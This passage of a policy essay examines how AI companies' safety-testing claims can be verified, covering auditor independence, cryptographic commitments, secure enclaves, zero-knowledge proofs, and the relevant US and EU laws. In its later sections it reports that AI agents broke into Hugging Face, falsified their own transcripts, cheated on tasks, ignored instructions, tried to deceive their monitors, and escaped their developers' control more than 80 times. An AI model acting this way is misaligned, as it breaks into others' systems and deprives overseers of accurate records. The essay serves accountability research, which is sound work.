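Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1 has serious loopholes. He says its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He also says it requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor of the company they are evaluating, but doesn't expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them. An evaluator's donors may also have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. In his hypothetical example, a company's founder gives his shares to his sister and leaves to start an evaluation group with money from their father's charity. While the founder is evaluating his old company, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary.

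The Forum could close most of these gaps with a longer disclosure form. But disclosure would not solve the problem Bak-Coleman raises about future access. An evaluator who wants to be invited back has a conflict of interest as long as the company controls the invitation.

### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence that such arrangements change what auditors report comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes a two-year experiment involving 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the existing system, each plant chose and paid an auditor, who measured its pollution and reported the readings to the state regulator.

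For about half of the plants, chosen at random, the researchers randomly assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent other technical staff to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also linked the auditors' pay to accuracy.

The repeat measurements, called back-checks, showed that 59% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air. Auditors working under the old system had reported only 7%, and many of their readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants responded by cutting their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest compared with the differences between plants. The worst polluters made most of the cuts.

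The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. That matters for AI because some of the changes would be much easier to copy than others.

Central payment would be the easiest, since it requires a fund but no extra auditors. Under a proposal in Tech Policy Press, the leading AI companies would pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, with the Frontier Model Forum convening the first members. An auditor could then upset one company without losing its income. But the Frontier Model Forum belongs to the AI companies, so the auditor would still depend on the industry as a whole. A levy run by a regulator would make the auditor more independent of the industry. Insurers could also pay, and they have a good reason to want accurate audits, because they lose money when an auditor understates a risk. Brundage and his co-authors don't choose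 between these models, but they wanted progress towards one by the end of 2026.

Random assignment works best when there are many interchangeable auditors. If only two groups can competently test whether a model helps with biological weapons, choosing between them at random changes little. An outside body could still make the choice, which would at least stop the company from picking the friendlier group.

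Back-checks would be possible but awkward. In Gujarat, a second team could measure the same chimney. Fathomai's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out that a language model can give a different answer when a question is repeated, so a second auditor could instead reread a random sample of the first auditor's transcripts and rerun a few tests. The company would have to give both auditors the same access, and under a voluntary arrangement it could refuse.

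The plants also had a reason to clean up, because Gujarat had legal limits on pollution and a regulator that could punish plants for exceeding them. A truthful report on an AI company may do less to change the company's behavior if nobody has set a limit.

### Few auditors and few agreed standards

Brundage and his co-authors estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full time on independent safety evaluation of the leading models. As of late 2025, they put METR's staff at 21 to 50 and Apollo's at 15 to 20. The UK's AI Security Institute had over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. If Apollo hasn't grown much since, the six people it is assigning to OpenAI are about a third of its staff.

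Anthropic's planned $1 billion over five years would pay for 200 AAL-2 audits a year at $1 million each. But if each audit took as much labour as Apollo's project, which took six people four months, 200 audits would need 400 people working all year. That may be more people than the entire field has. Money can attract new people, but they need time to learn the work, and the companies they would audit want to hire the same experts.

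Computing power adds to the cost. The free OpenAI credits that the Hugging Face investigators used were worth about as much as a whole AAL-1 audit, for which the paper's estimate is $300,000 to $600,000. A small non-profit would find it hard to pay for that much computing itself, so even if it refuses a company's fees, it may still depend on the company's computers.

The paper suggests training academics and letting them work on audits under an accredited lead. Large accounting firms could also form teams with small specialist firms. Auditors may also need some legal protection, because a company whose share price falls after an unfavorable report could sue an auditor that has a tiny fraction of its money. Brundage and his co-authors would protect only auditors who follow good practice. Otherwise, a careless auditor and a careless developer might both escape responsibility.

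Even a well-staffed auditor needs criteria. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) described AI assurance as fragmented and largely ad hoc. According to the UK AISI, government institutes have started to publish guidance, including Canada's on what evaluators should disclose and France's on what to do first when resources are short. But auditors of the leading models still have no accepted and sufficiently detailed set of criteria. They may therefore have to judge a company against its own policy, which is easy to pass if the policy is vague.

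### The case against early standards

Writing detailed standards quickly could make auditors' findings less trustworthy. Once companies know exactly what an auditor will measure, they can improve their results without reducing the risk, an effect known as Goodhart's law. Auditors have an incentive to accept this, because completing a checklist is cheaper and legally safer than searching for unexpected dangers.

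AI standards also become outdated quickly. Early rules often used the computing power spent on pre-training to decide which models needed scrutiny. Developers have since gotten more of their gains from reinforcement learning and from letting models compute for longer before answering. A rule based only on pre-training compute could now miss some of the models that most need scrutiny.

An auditing specification from ETSI, a European standards body, illustrates both sides of the argument. Help Net Security's *Audits for AI systems that keep changing* (2026) describes how the specification turns requirements into measurements that software can track automatically, with new assessments on a schedule or whenever the model changes. It also allows for outside auditors. Such auditing would be good at detecting that someone had quietly switched off a filter, but poor at detecting a danger for which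 nobody had written a measurement. A company could also tune its model to the thresholds.

Without standards, companies can shop for a lenient auditor, and one audit is hard to compare with another. Brundage and his co-authors want lasting goals with methods that auditors can change, which seems the right compromise. Rules about payment, conflicts of interest and what a report must disclose won't become obsolete when a new kind of model appears, so there is little reason to delay them. Rules that prescribe particular tests should be easy to replace, and auditors should always have time to look for problems those tests don't cover.

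Flexible methods make it harder to tell a thoughtful auditor from a lazy one, so the paper proposes a non-profit body to oversee auditors. It would be modeled mainly on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after Enron's collapse to inspect the auditors of listed companies. The new body would set standards, subject to government approval, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Several governments could appoint members of its board, and many members would come from outside both the AI and auditing industries.

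Such a body could have a second auditor repeat part of an audit with the same access, much like the back-checks in Gujarat. With only a handful of auditors to check, it could examine each one closely. But it would have to draw its inspectors from the same few hundred people, and withdrawing accreditation from even one group could leave nobody qualified to test for some dangers.

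## Cryptographic proof of what was tested and when

Someone could rewrite a company's records before an inspector sees them. Cryptography can rule out some kinds of rewriting without making the records public, and the simplest method costs almost nothing.

### Hash commitments

A hash function turns any file into a short string of fixed length, called a hash, which is 64 characters long in one common version. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same hash.

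A company can commit to a file by publishing its hash. Months later, it can show the file to an auditor, who hashes it and compares the result with the published hash. If they match, the file existed when the company published the hash, and nobody has altered it since.

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) explains that a good commitment is "binding", so the company can't later produce a different file, and "hiding", so outsiders learn nothing about the contents. A bare hash doesn't hide a file that is easy to guess. If the file says only "The model fails above 2%", a rival can hash that sentence with every likely number until one matches. The company prevents this by adding a long random string to the file before hashing it and keeping the string secret until it reveals the file.

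The date has to come from someone other than the company. A timestamping service can sign the hash together with the time. *Mandato* (2026), a design for recording what AI agents do, combines such timestamps with a chain, in which the hash of each record also covers the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

Here H is the hash function, rᵢ is the new record and ‖ means joining two pieces of data. If someone changes an old record, every later hash changes, so anyone who kept a later hash can detect the change.

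The design also lets one timestamp cover a whole batch of records. The software hashes the records, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash is left. To reveal one record out of a million, the company supplies it with about 20 other hashes, and the auditor uses them together to recompute the final hash. An auditor could check the safety records from ten random days this way without reading the rest.

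If OpenAI had timestamped a launch plan for GPT-4 in August 2022, it could prove that the plan came before most of the testing. It can't create that proof retrospectively, because a hash published today shows only that the file exists today.

### Dating a test run

A timestamp gives the latest date on which someone could have made a file. To establish the earliest date, the company needs a number nobody could have known in advance, such as the result of a public lottery. Anything that depends on the number must have been made after the number was drawn.

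The number has to affect the tests themselves. If it only had to appear at the top of the file, a company could finish its tests in January, add a number from March and make old results look new.

Suppose a company plans to release a model on 1 April. Its test plan contains 20,000 questions, the grading rules, a pass mark, and a rule for using a random number that a public service will publish at noon on 10 March. The rule uses that number to select 1,000 of the questions and to generate seeds, which fix the random choices the model makes as it writes.

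| Date | What happens | What an auditor can later conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The company timestamps the hash of its test plan | The questions, rules and pass mark existed by this date |
| 8 March | It timestamps the hash of the checkpoint | The model existed before anyone knew which questions the rule would select |
| 10 March, noon | The public service publishes the random number | The test run came after this |
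| 13 March | The company timestamps the hash of its results log | The test run ended by this date |

The auditor then receives the plan, the log and access to the checkpoint, checks all three hashes and reruns 20 of the questions with the same seeds. If the answers match, the company almost certainly didn't write them before noon on 10 March, because it didn't know the seeds. For this check to work, the company's software has to give the same answer every time for the same seed, which takes some engineering because small rounding differences can change a word. The auditor can conclude, without the company publishing any questions, that the run took place within about three days, on that checkpoint, with a pass mark fixed in advance.

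*Evaluation Cards* asks developers to report whether they used a method of this kind, such as publishing hashes of test plans they keep private.

### What the dates don't prove

The company could have run all 20,000 questions in February and then chosen a pass mark it knew the model would meet. Nothing in the table would reveal this. It could also have committed to five plans and shown the auditor only the most flattering one. A public register that numbered each company's commitments would reveal that the other four plans existed, but it would not reveal the February run.

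Selective reporting of this kind happens. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a leading developer that tested 27 private versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and published the top scorer. A timestamp on that model's results would have been genuine, but it would not have revealed the other 26 versions.

A chain of hashes can reveal that someone removed a record, but it also can't reveal that someone ran a test and never recorded it. Nor can it show whether a record was accurate when it was hashed. The agents in the Hugging Face incident falsified parts of their own transcripts, and hashing those transcripts afterwards would only have shown whether anyone changed the false version later.

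The method can show even less about effort. To support a claim of six months' work, a company could publish a commitment every week, each based on that week's random number. The 26 commitments would prove only that a record was made every week, and a simple script could make those records without anyone doing any safety work.

Compute accounting could close part of this gap. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines it as systematically tracking how a company uses its computing power, partly to reduce uncertainty about undisclosed runs, and describes it as technically challenging. It would be better at exposing a hidden training run than a hidden test, because putting 20,000 questions to a model takes far less computing power than training it. The practice run in February could easily go unnoticed among the company's other computing.

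### Hardware that certifies a test

In the example, the auditor needed the checkpoint to rerun the questions. Companies guard their models closely, and evaluators are often just as reluctant to share private questions. A secure enclave is a sealed-off part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts, so that even the machine's owner can't read it. If the test runs inside one, the enclave can keep both the model and the questions secret and certify how the test was run.

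Trask and colleagues describe how the certificate works. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a signing key from them. As the enclave starts, the chip hashes each layer of software and signs a report of the hashes. The auditor checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compares the hashes with those of the expected software. If the software's source code is public and always produces an identical program, anyone can work out the expected hashes. The auditor also sends the enclave a fresh random number that must appear in the report, so the company can't reuse an old report.

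In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) used an enclave to certify safety tests. The company loads its encrypted model, the auditor loads the encrypted test, and the enclave runs the test on the model. The enclave then issues a certificate that ties the result to the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions, and publishes it in a public log. A company could not simply edit the result, but it could still run the test in ten enclaves and publish only the best result, unless the rules required it to publish every certificate.

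Their prototype ran a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on ordinary processors without graphics chips. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, while an ordinary graphics chip running the uncompressed model produced 202. The prototype cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the graphics chip's 12 cents. Schnabl and colleagues give the ratio as 21.7, which seems to compare only the two kinds of processor and leave out the cost of the enclave itself.

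Newer chips have greatly reduced the method's overhead. Trask and colleagues put it below 5%, citing a post by NVIDIA. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* claims up to 98% of normal speed and support for up to eight linked chips. Both figures come from the company that sells the hardware, but even if the real overhead were several times higher, the method would still be practical for a safety test.

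In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a trial of this technology on its Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite model. AVERI, the auditing institute that Brundage runs, tested the model with unused questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry group MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own questions. OpenMined, which supplied the software, reports in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights and Google DeepMind couldn't see the questions or answers. According to the newsletter MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), only AVERI decrypted and graded the answers from its run.

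The trial is the most realistic so far, but an outsider would still have had to trust Google a good deal. AVERI knew and accepted that it could not inspect all of Google's code for running the model, because some of it was proprietary. Outsiders also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system to check its hash, and Google's services signed and verified the certificate. Trask and colleagues explain that an enclave's protection should fail only if the cloud provider and the chip maker collude. That is reassuring when the cloud provider is a neutral third party, but here Google was both the cloud provider and the company under test.

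The trial was designed mainly to keep secrets and was not an attempt to verify a claim in a system card. The model was also small and well behind Google's best by August 2026. Models with trillions of weights need many linked machines, which Trask and colleagues list as future work. They say the main bottleneck is now the human work of reviewing code and negotiating legal agreements.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of a test result

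A company can also prove a test result without special hardware by using a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For a safety test, the statement might be "the model whose hash-like commitment we published on 8 March gets this score on these questions". The company expresses the model's calculations as a large set of equations and commits to the values in them. The auditor's software checks the equations at random points, where a false calculation would almost certainly fail.

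*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a cryptographic proof of a language model's test score. The auditor chooses how to score the model, and the company commits to the weights. The auditor chooses the test texts only after that. The company then returns the score with a proof, which the auditor can check in under half a second.

The order of these steps matters because a company that knows the test data before it commits can get a valid certificate for a bad model, as Luck and colleagues showed. One of their models scored over 99% on the audit data and under 30% on fresh data of the same kind. Six of the nine published schemes they examined were at least partly vulnerable. Their remedy is to use fresh data that is independent of the model and its training. The invented company above would fail this requirement, because it wrote all 20,000 questions itself and could have trained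 the model on them. Someone else should have supplied the questions after 8 March.

These proofs are also slow to produce. The table shows figures for several systems, reported by Liang and colleagues and by Gong, Liu and Li (2026) in *Hollow-LLM Attack*.

| System | What it proves | Size of model | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkGPT | One output came from the committed model | GPT-2, a small model from 2019 | About 25 seconds |
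| zkLLM | One output came from the committed model | 13 billion weights | Under 15 minutes |
| zkLLMPoT | The committed model's score on a text of 512 tokens | 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights | 41 to 59 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | The same | 13 billion weights | 131 seconds |
| ZKAudit | One step of training | 3.5 million weights | 328 seconds |
| Kaizen | One step of training | 10.1 million weights | 882 seconds |

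The zkLLMPoT times are estimates. Liang and colleagues timed the main operations separately on made-up numbers and added the times together, so they have not yet timed a complete proof about a real model's behaviour.

At 131 seconds each, generating proofs for 1,000 short questions would take about a day and a half on one chip, which is feasible, but long tasks would take much longer. METR let DeepSeek-R1 process up to 8 million tokens in a single run. At the same rate, proving one such run would take more than three weeks, even for a model with only 13 billion weights. The actual time would be longer because each token also depends on the earlier ones.

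The proof may also cover less than it seems to. In zkLLMPoT, a safety score can measure how likely the model is to produce a given refusal. That is useful evidence, but it doesn't show what the model would do after an hour of persuasion. If another model grades the answers, a proof that covers the grading would also certify that model's mistakes. Gong and colleagues add that a valid proof doesn't show how much computing went into an answer, so a company can't use one to prove that it ran a model as large as it claims.

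A company could also publish a cryptographic commitment to the questions and prove the model's score without revealing them. The public would then know that the model passed, but not whether the questions were any good, so someone trustworthy would still have to read them.

### Proofs of training

Many of OpenAI's claims about GPT-4 were about training the model to behave better, and testing the finished model can't confirm them. A proof of training would show that a model came from running a stated procedure on particular data. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) traces the idea to earlier work on "proof of learning", which aimed to prove that a training process took place rather than just report a hash of the final model.

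*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes how a company could answer an auditor's questions about its data while keeping the data private. The company would first commit cryptographically to the data, then give each answer with a proof that it is correct. An auditor might ask how many training examples taught the model to refuse a request. A company that said it spent months on safety training would then have to give a number, though it would still need timestamps to show when the training happened.

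Nobody can yet prove cryptographically how a leading model was trained. Training is much harder to prove than a single answer because it is long, often random, and each step depends on the ones before it (*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, 2026). At Kaizen's speed, proving 10,000 training steps for a network with 10 million weights would take 102 days. Leading language models are thousands of times larger.

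Liang and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving training out of the proof. With their method, a company could still prove that its launch version scores better than an early version on questions an auditor chose. That would support the part of the six-month claim about results, but not the parts about content or effort.

### Matching the released model to the tested one

Verification is easiest when anyone can download the model. The company publishes a hash of the weights it tested, and users compare it with the hash of the file they receive. This takes minutes and needs no cooperation from the company after the release.

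When a company keeps the model on its own computers, users can't hash it. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the company runs the public service in an enclave too. The enclave hashes the weights as they load and stops if the hash differs from the one in the test certificate. Each answer then comes with a certificate that links it to the tested model. This would have helped in the dispute over o3, where OpenAI said that the tested checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. But an auditor who compares hashes can tell only that two versions differ, not whether the difference is a trivial fix or months of training.

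Companies also have honest reasons to run a version with different weights. They may compress a model to save money, which gives it a new hash. Schnabl and colleagues propose certifying that one version is a compressed copy of the other, so that a company can test the smaller version and release the full one. That seems too lenient for safety claims, because the two versions can perform differently. In their tests, the compressed model scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test and the uncompressed one 58.9%, although part of the gap came from a difference in how much text the models could handle.

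Even identical weights don't guarantee the same product. A company can make a model much more willing to help with a dangerous request by rewriting its standing instructions, removing a filter or letting it use a web browser, and none of this changes the hash of the weights. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a system for the simpler job of judging grant applications. Its certificate covers the instructions and scoring rules as well as the model.

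An AI company could do the same by publishing a signed list of hashes for the weights, instructions, filters and tool settings, with a new list after each change. For a busy product, the list might change every day. Most changes would be harmless, and some would be urgent repairs that nobody would want to delay for a full round of testing, so someone would have to decide in advance which changes require new tests. The list would also miss some changes, because a model that searches the web can encounter a new malicious page even when the company hasn't changed any settings.

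### What leading companies have done

No leading company appears to use these methods to back the safety claims it makes when it releases a model. Google's 2026 trial came closest. In 2024, Anthropic took part in a much smaller trial with OpenMined and the UK's AI Security Institute, in which they tested GPT-2 on five rows of data. This showed that the software worked but provided no evidence about the safety of Anthropic's models.

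The technology for proofs of training and zero-knowledge proofs of long tests isn't ready, so companies can't be blamed for not using them. But hash commitments are decades old, and a company could publish one for its next test plan in an afternoon.

A company may hesitate to timestamp its test plan before testing because testers often find broken questions halfway through and need to change the plan. It could timestamp the revised plan as well and explain the change. An auditor could then judge whether the company had fixed a bad question or dropped one that the model kept failing.

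## What the law requires companies to show

The checks described so far work only if the company agrees to them. A law can force a company to publish facts or hand over records, and punish it for lying. But as of December 2026, none of the AI safety laws in California, New York, Illinois or the European Union requires a developer to state how many months it tested a model.

Those laws are also too recent to cover what OpenAI wrote about GPT-4 in 2023. They could apply to a company that releases a model today and writes, "we spent six months on safety before release".

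### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers "frontier" models, which are those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The full text is in AGORA, a database of AI laws, under *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report, which can be part of the system card. The report must give the release date and summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. A catastrophic risk is roughly the risk that a model helps to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The release date marks the end of the six months, but the law doesn't require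 the company to publish the date they began.

SB 53 also bans companies from making "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. For large developers, the ban extends to statements about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances.

A false claim of six months of safety testing could easily fall outside this ban. The company could argue that "safety" meant reducing insults and invented facts, which have little to do with catastrophes. If the true figure was five and a half months, a court might not consider the error material. The state would have a much better case if the company had told the public it spent six months testing whether its model could help build weapons, when it had spent three weeks.

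The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. That is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that makes just over $500 million, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. Before passing the bill, the legislature cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and added the good-faith exception, according to the California State Assembly. An earlier draft would also have required yearly outside audits from 2030, according to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025).

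SB 53 does not require companies to keep their test logs. A company that redacts a document it has to publish must explain why and keep the unredacted information for five years, but this rule doesn't cover logs the company never planned to publish. The law also gives no agency a special right to inspect a company's tests, so the Attorney General has to rely on general investigative powers.

A company could make a minimum testing time enforceable by writing it into its safety framework, because SB 53 penalises large developers that break their own frameworks. If the company committed to four weeks of weapons tests before each release, testing for only three would be a violation. The risk of a penalty gives companies a reason not to make such a commitment.

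### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and a heavily amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, published by the New York State Senate, copies much of SB 53 almost word for word, including the ban on false statements and the good-faith exception. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

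New York adds an office within its Department of Financial Services, funded by large developers. These developers must file a statement with the office naming their main owners and a contact person for official questions. They must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, whereas California usually allows 15 days. None of these rules requires developers to say how long they tested their models.

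Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect on 1 January 2027. It broadly follows the other two laws but adds compulsory audits, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. A large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The auditor assesses whether the company has complied with the Act and whether its internal controls are good enough to keep it compliant.

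The company must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. A summary of the findings and a redacted report then go to the public and the state's emergency agency and Attorney General within 30 days (Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*).

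Of the three states' requirements, these audits come closest to checking a claim about testing before release. But the auditor checks compliance with the Act, so a sentence on a product page may be irrelevant to the audit unless it misleads people about catastrophic risk. An auditor who looked into the six months could at least ask for dated logs, which a reader of a system card can't do.

### California's two laws on auditors

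California passed two more laws in September 2026, and neither requires companies to be audited. SB 813 requires a state agency to write criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in AI risk. A designated auditor may charge market rates to the companies it assesses, but its fees can't depend on the result (final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026).

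The law's most immediate use may be in court. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, an audit done to a standard identified under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. That would give companies some reason to get audited voluntarily, though a good report wouldn't be a complete defence.

The other law, AB 1405, requires a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, unregistered auditors may not sell or carry out the audits the law covers. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors must sign and date a statement that they followed the law's rules, and people can report misconduct to the state. The signed statement would link a misleading audit to a named person.

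### The European Union

The EU AI Act is stricter about what regulators can see. Its toughest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must test such a model, including by attacking it, and document the tests and results. The required documentation includes training time but has no entry for testing time.

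The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, gives more detail. It is voluntary, but it is the simplest way for a company to show that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Around the time of release, signatories give the European Commission's AI Office a "Model Report" that covers the risk assessment, the test results, any reports from external evaluators, and the access and resources that testers had.

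The code also comes closest to setting a minimum time for tests, giving 20 business days as an indication of adequate time for most systemic risks and methods. Signatories must also use independent external evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. The second exception could matter a lot because there are few qualified evaluators.

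Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. It can fine a company up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a company for giving it incorrect or misleading information.

If the European Commission asked a company to support its claim of six months of safety testing, a false answer could cost the company far more than a false statement under California's SB 53. The public might never learn of the request, because the company has to publish at most a summary of its Model Report and officials must protect trade secrets.

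### Claims a company can't support

Consumer-protection law is much older than any of these rules, and it fits the six-month sentence better because it covers ordinary statements to customers, whether or not they concern a catastrophe.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Its long-standing policy on advertising requires a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. A company that says "tests show" must have those tests. The FTC can treat an unsupported claim as deceptive even if nobody proves it false, because readers will assume the company had evidence.

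A number therefore exposes a company more than a vague boast does. "Our most carefully tested model" is close to the kind of sales talk that courts tend to ignore. "Six months" is a factual claim that the company must be able to support, so before publishing it, the company should have at least start and end dates and some record of the work in between.

Even a true number can be deceptive if it leaves a false impression. If most of the six months went into making the model more pleasant to use, a customer could reasonably feel misled. The FTC would also have to show that the claim was material, meaning likely to affect a customer's decision. That seems plausible for a hospital choosing a model, but less so for someone who wants help writing a poem.

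California's Attorney General can ask a business for the evidence behind a factual advertising claim within a year of the claim's last appearance. In the EU, courts and consumer authorities can ask a trader for evidence of a factual claim and treat the claim as inaccurate if the evidence is missing or insufficient. Unlike the AI laws, these rules can put the burden of supporting a claim on the company that made it.

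The FTC usually responds to a company's first deceptive statement by obtaining an order to stop, with civil penalties if the company breaks the order. California can seek penalties for the first statement.

The table applies the main laws to one sentence, "we spent six months on safety before release".

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Who must record the six months? | Who could demand the records? | What follows if it is false? |
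|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Nobody | The Attorney General, through general powers | Up to $1 million for a large developer, if the claim concerns catastrophic risk and no exception applies |
| New York RAISE Act | Starts 1 January 2027 | Nobody | The Attorney General, through general powers | The same, rising to $3 million for a repeat |
| Illinois SB 315 | Starts 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 | Nobody directly | The yearly auditor, if the records bear on compliance | The auditor may report a violation to the state |
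| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed; main deadlines in 2028 and 2029 | Nobody | An auditor the company chooses to hire | Nothing directly |
| EU AI Act | Commission can enforce since August 2026 | Nobody directly; signatories of the code describe testers' resources | The European Commission | A fine if the company gives the Commission the false figure |
| Consumer-protection law | In force | The company, in practice, since it needs evidence for the claim | The FTC, state attorneys general and European consumer authorities | An order to stop, and in some cases penalties |

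### The Trade Commission's inquiry

The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reported that the FTC had opened the inquiry that summer. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reported that the inquiry concerned alleged unfair or deceptive acts and possible harm to consumers.

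In October, the FTC sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, citing a source quoted by Axios, reports that the agency asked for documents about security incidents and safeguards, as well as some marketing materials. The source also said the agency planned to seek testimony from top executives.

The request for marketing materials is the most relevant here because an investigator who has both the advertisements and the internal records can compare them. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) noted that, at the start of October, the agency had not said whether it had found any violation, and an investigation is not evidence that either company deceived anyone.

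### California against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the July attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. He accused OpenAI of breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and of creating a public nuisance. Both are general legal claims that predate modern AI.

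California alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The state says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because the company tested the models in a flawed environment without proper oversight (Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026)). The testing itself allegedly put the public in danger. A company could truthfully claim six months of testing even if it had tested recklessly.

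The suit also alleges deception. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta called OpenAI's promises about safety and security deceptive because its models ignored instructions, cheated on tasks and tried to deceive their monitors. A model's misbehavior doesn't by itself make a statement about testing false. To win on the deception claim, the state will have to identify particular statements and show they were likely to mislead people.

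OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents broke into Hugging Face. The disputed questions are what the company knew beforehand, whether its safeguards were unreasonable, and whether its statements misled the public. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reported that no court had ruled on any of these questions.

Bonta also said the attack was "only one of 80 known incidents", in a statement quoted in AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK pointed out that these are cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

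OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said the company had tried extensively and transparently to understand the problem, published technical and independent reports, and strengthened its safeguards. He said it would keep working with the Attorney General's office.

The state wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the penalty would be only $200,000 per defendant. But for false statements, California courts have sometimes counted a violation for each victim or each message sent, which could make the total far larger.

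### Records and testimony in court

A lawsuit can force a company to disclose evidence that it withheld from the evaluators it invited. If the case isn't dismissed early, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. A judge can order a reluctant company to comply and punish it for destroying evidence. Lawyers commonly request records like the staff messages that OpenAI's embedded evaluators can't read.

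If a company claims that it spent six months on safety testing before release, lawyers could ask for the original launch plan, the test schedule and staff messages about the release date. They could also ask the person who wrote the claim where the six-month figure came from, which might settle the matter faster than a cryptographic proof would.

Government lawyers can seek evidence even before they sue. Bonta's office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October, a month before it filed its lawsuit. Private plaintiffs can also challenge how long a company spent on testing. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025 and alleged, among other things, that it had squeezed months of planned safety testing of GPT-4o into one week. The allegation resembles the anonymous accounts in the Washington Post, but in a lawsuit a court can order OpenAI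 to produce the relevant records.

Lawsuits don't reliably inform the public, though. A judge may seal documents to protect trade secrets, and many cases settle before anyone presents the evidence in open court. A lawsuit also requires someone with grounds to sue, so courts will rarely examine a false claim that nobody notices.

### What employees can report

Employees are among the few people who can notice a false claim about safety. SB 53 protects staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a suspected violation of the Act, including a materially false statement it bans, to the Attorney General, a federal authority or someone inside the company with power to act. The company may not punish them for reporting or make them sign a contract that forbids reporting.

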